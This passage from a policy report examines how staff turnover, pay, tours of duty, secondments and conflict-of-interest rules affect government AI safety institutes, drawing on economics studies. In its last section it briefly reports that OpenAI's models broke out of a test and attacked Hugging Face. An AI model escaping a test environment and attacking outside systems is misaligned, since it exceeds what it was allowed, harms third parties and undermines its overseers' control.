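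These inputs are assumptions, because none of the three bodies appears to publish how long its staff stay or how long its posts are empty. The formula also ignores the time colleagues spend training newcomers. If an experienced tester gives a quarter of her time to each newcomer for six months, the 70% falls to 65%. But a newcomer from an AI company may know more about the latest models than the person who left, so some turnover can improve a team.

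Short stays do the most damage in the top job. A director who needs six months to learn the job and leaves after three has worked, on average, at a quarter of normal output. Chris Fall, who led the US centre for three months, had previously run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That experience probably made him more productive than this, but the centre lost most of the benefit of it when he left.

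### Two studies from outside AI

It is hard to show that better staff or more stable staffing improves a public service, because good people may choose offices that already work well, and offices with difficult jobs may wear their staff out. Two groups of economists found ways around this problem.

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis et al., 2020) studies US federal offices that buy services and building work. It compares each office's competence, measured by a survey of federal employees, with the delays and extra costs on its contracts. To separate cause from effect, it uses the deaths of certain employees, which can make an office less competent but normally have nothing to do with how difficult its contracts are.

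When an office's competence rose by one standard deviation, delays and cost overruns each fell by roughly a quarter, and the office renegotiated fewer contracts. The researchers estimated that if every office had been as competent as NASA's, the contracts they studied would have had 4.8 million fewer days of delay and $6.7 billion less in cost overruns. Cooperation within the office seemed to matter most.

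However, part of the effect may come from disruption rather than lost skill, because a death also upsets colleagues and leaves a post empty. The study is still directly relevant to some of a safety body's work. For example, a team skilled in procurement might have shortened the one- to two-year delays in Canada's purchase of computers for AI researchers. The study is much less relevant to whether skilled testers find more flaws, because finding flaws has no contractual deadline against which to measure delays.

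*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party had narrowly won an election with towns where it had narrowly lost. Because the results were so close, the towns were otherwise much alike. New parties replaced many more municipal staff, including teachers and school heads, than re-elected parties did.

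Pupils' test scores in municipal schools then fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. That loss is small for one child but large across a whole school system. Scores did not fall in local schools that the town didn't control, so a general local problem, such as a weak economy, probably doesn't explain the fall.

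Turnover may not explain the whole fall, because the new mayors may also have changed other things in the schools. The US centre still faces a similar risk, since a change of government can also bring a change of staff there. Nobody knows whether the damage would be larger or smaller. It could be larger because new testers may not be able to reuse last year's tests the way new teachers can reuse last year's textbooks.

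### Paying specialists more

UK AISI pays its specialists more than most civil servants earn, and a randomised experiment in Mexico suggests that higher pay can help with recruitment. In 2011 the Mexican government advertised public jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that the higher wage attracted more able applicants, who were no less interested in public service. But the experiment mainly measured who applied and accepted, not how well they later did the job.

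The main objections to raising testers' pay are cost and fairness. A rise of $100,000 for each of 50 testers would cost $5 million a year, half of the US centre's budget, and would still leave them far behind the best-paid people at AI companies. Policy officers earning a third as much may also resent the gap. A public body can't outbid AI companies, but it may not have to. Mint reports that many of UK AISI's technical staff took pay cuts to join from AI companies and other employers.

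People who accept a pay cut to work on AI safety have probably already decided that AI is dangerous. That belief may make them work harder, but it may also lead them to see danger in unclear results. To check for this bias, managers could ask someone to rescore a sample of the results without knowing which model produced them.

### Tours of duty

Michael Kratsios of the White House science office told Congress in July 2026 that the US centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. These are short periods of public service, after which people usually return to industry or a university. The obvious objection is that staff turnover would be high by design.

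But everyone knows when a tour will end, so the body can recruit the next person before then. With two-year tours and no gap between them, the usable share is 88%, compared with 83% for staff who stay four years and leave a six-month gap. If the body starts looking only after each person leaves, the share drops to 70%. The value of tours therefore depends heavily on whether the body recruits successors in advance.

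Conflicts of interest are a more serious objection. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic in 18 months may hesitate to embarrass it. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

The prospect of a private-sector job can also make staff enforce rules more aggressively. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan and co-authors, 2015) found that lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, who later joined private law firms had on the whole pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill.

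AI testers could behave in either way. An AI company that wants to find its own flaws should prefer to hire a tester who has found many flaws before. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so a tester who angers one loses a large share of the possible jobs, whereas a lawyer can choose from hundreds of firms. The patent study is therefore probably the closer comparison for a tester who wants to work at a particular company.

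### Secondments

On a secondment, someone works for the body temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. Secondments from AI companies would bring in people who know the newest models, but those people would have divided loyalties. They might go easy on their employer's models, look too hard for faults in a competitor's, or learn a competitor's secrets. If they were kept away from their employer's and competitors' models, they could still do useful work such as building software and training other staff, but the body most needs them to work on those models.

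Britain already uses an AI developer's money to pay for specialists in government. Meta gave $1 million for AI fellows to spend a year building tools for public services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, runs the fellowship. The fellows work on problems such as road repairs and do not test Meta's models, so the conflict of interest is slight. Meta's money would be a much worse way to pay for a post at UK AISI, which tests AI models.

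Other employers pose less of a problem. An American law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies. These loans can last up to two years, with a possible extension to four. Institutes can also lend people to each other. An agreement in May 2026 made exchanges between the British and Australian institutes possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Exchanges spread knowledge but don't increase the total number of testers.

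### Contractors and shared tools

Contractors can start quickly and leave when the work is finished, which suits a sudden need such as evaluating five new models in three weeks. The AI Office has the legal power to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. But the companies that are good at this work often sell it to AI developers too, and they take much of what they learned with them when they leave. The body also still needs experts of its own to choose good contractors, write the contract and notice a poor result.

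Shared testing tools let a small team do more. A country that uses Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, doesn't have to write its own and can recruit people who already know the tool. But if the tool scores a certain kind of answer wrongly, every institute that uses it may reach the same wrong conclusion. Developers can also train their models on published tests, so each institute needs some private tests and staff to write them.

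### Rules for conflicts of interest

Every one of these remedies can create a conflict, and a rule can reduce most of them.

| Source of help | Possible conflict | Rule that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff hired from companies | They may still own shares in a developer | Sell the shares before starting |
| Tours of duty | They may want a job with a company they test | A paid year's wait before joining that company |
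| Secondments from developers | Their employer expects them back | No access to any company's unreleased models |
| Contractors | They may have developers as clients | Publish the client list and repeat some of their tests |
| Shared tools | A developer may help to write the test | Let people from outside the company check the scoring |

Large bodies can apply strict conflict-of-interest rules more easily than small ones. Suppose nobody may test a former employer's models for two years. A body with 100 testers, including 15 former employees of each of three AI companies, still has at least 85 people to test any model. A team of five with two former employees of one company has only three people to test that company's models, and the team's best expert might not be among them.

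A director can't step aside so easily, because whether to publish a finding about a leading company is often the most important decision the director makes. Collin Burns lost his job at the US centre because of his Anthropic background, which would have raised this problem under any administration. A deputy with no ties to Anthropic could have made those decisions, provided the director had no say in the deputy's pay or promotion.

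### Does staffing explain the results?

There is no study of an AI safety body comparable to those from Brazil and the US procurement offices. The best direct evidence is METR's admission that limited capacity can delay or prevent its tests. METR isn't a government body, but it does similar work and has little reason to make this up.

The British evidence is weaker. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, according to The New York Times. A team without experienced testers could hardly have done this. But no other government institute outside the United States had access to the model, so nobody knows how quickly a smaller institute would have finished. Five months later, UK AISI still had more than 100 technical staff but couldn't test Mythos 5.1 because it had no access to the model.

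Staffing and budget limits have hampered enforcement of the EU's AI Act, according to New York Times reporting based on interviews with more than 20 people and summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The reporters also found a legal uncertainty that hiring more staff can't resolve. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the act applied, because it generally exempts tests that take place before a model's release.

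The American centre's troubles are even harder to blame on its size. It stopped publishing its model assessments because the administration told it to. In July 2026, according to NDTV, the White House also left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws. This is a guess, but a centre with twice as many engineers might have seemed more useful to the White House.

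The bodies could collect much better evidence with almost no extra work by recording the reason each time a test is late or doesn't happen. Suppose an institute misses ten tests in a year: six because a company or government refused access, three because no tester was free, and one because no computers were available. Hiring more testers could have prevented at most three of these. A minister with that record could see that the next million pounds should go to recruitment only if someone is also working on access.
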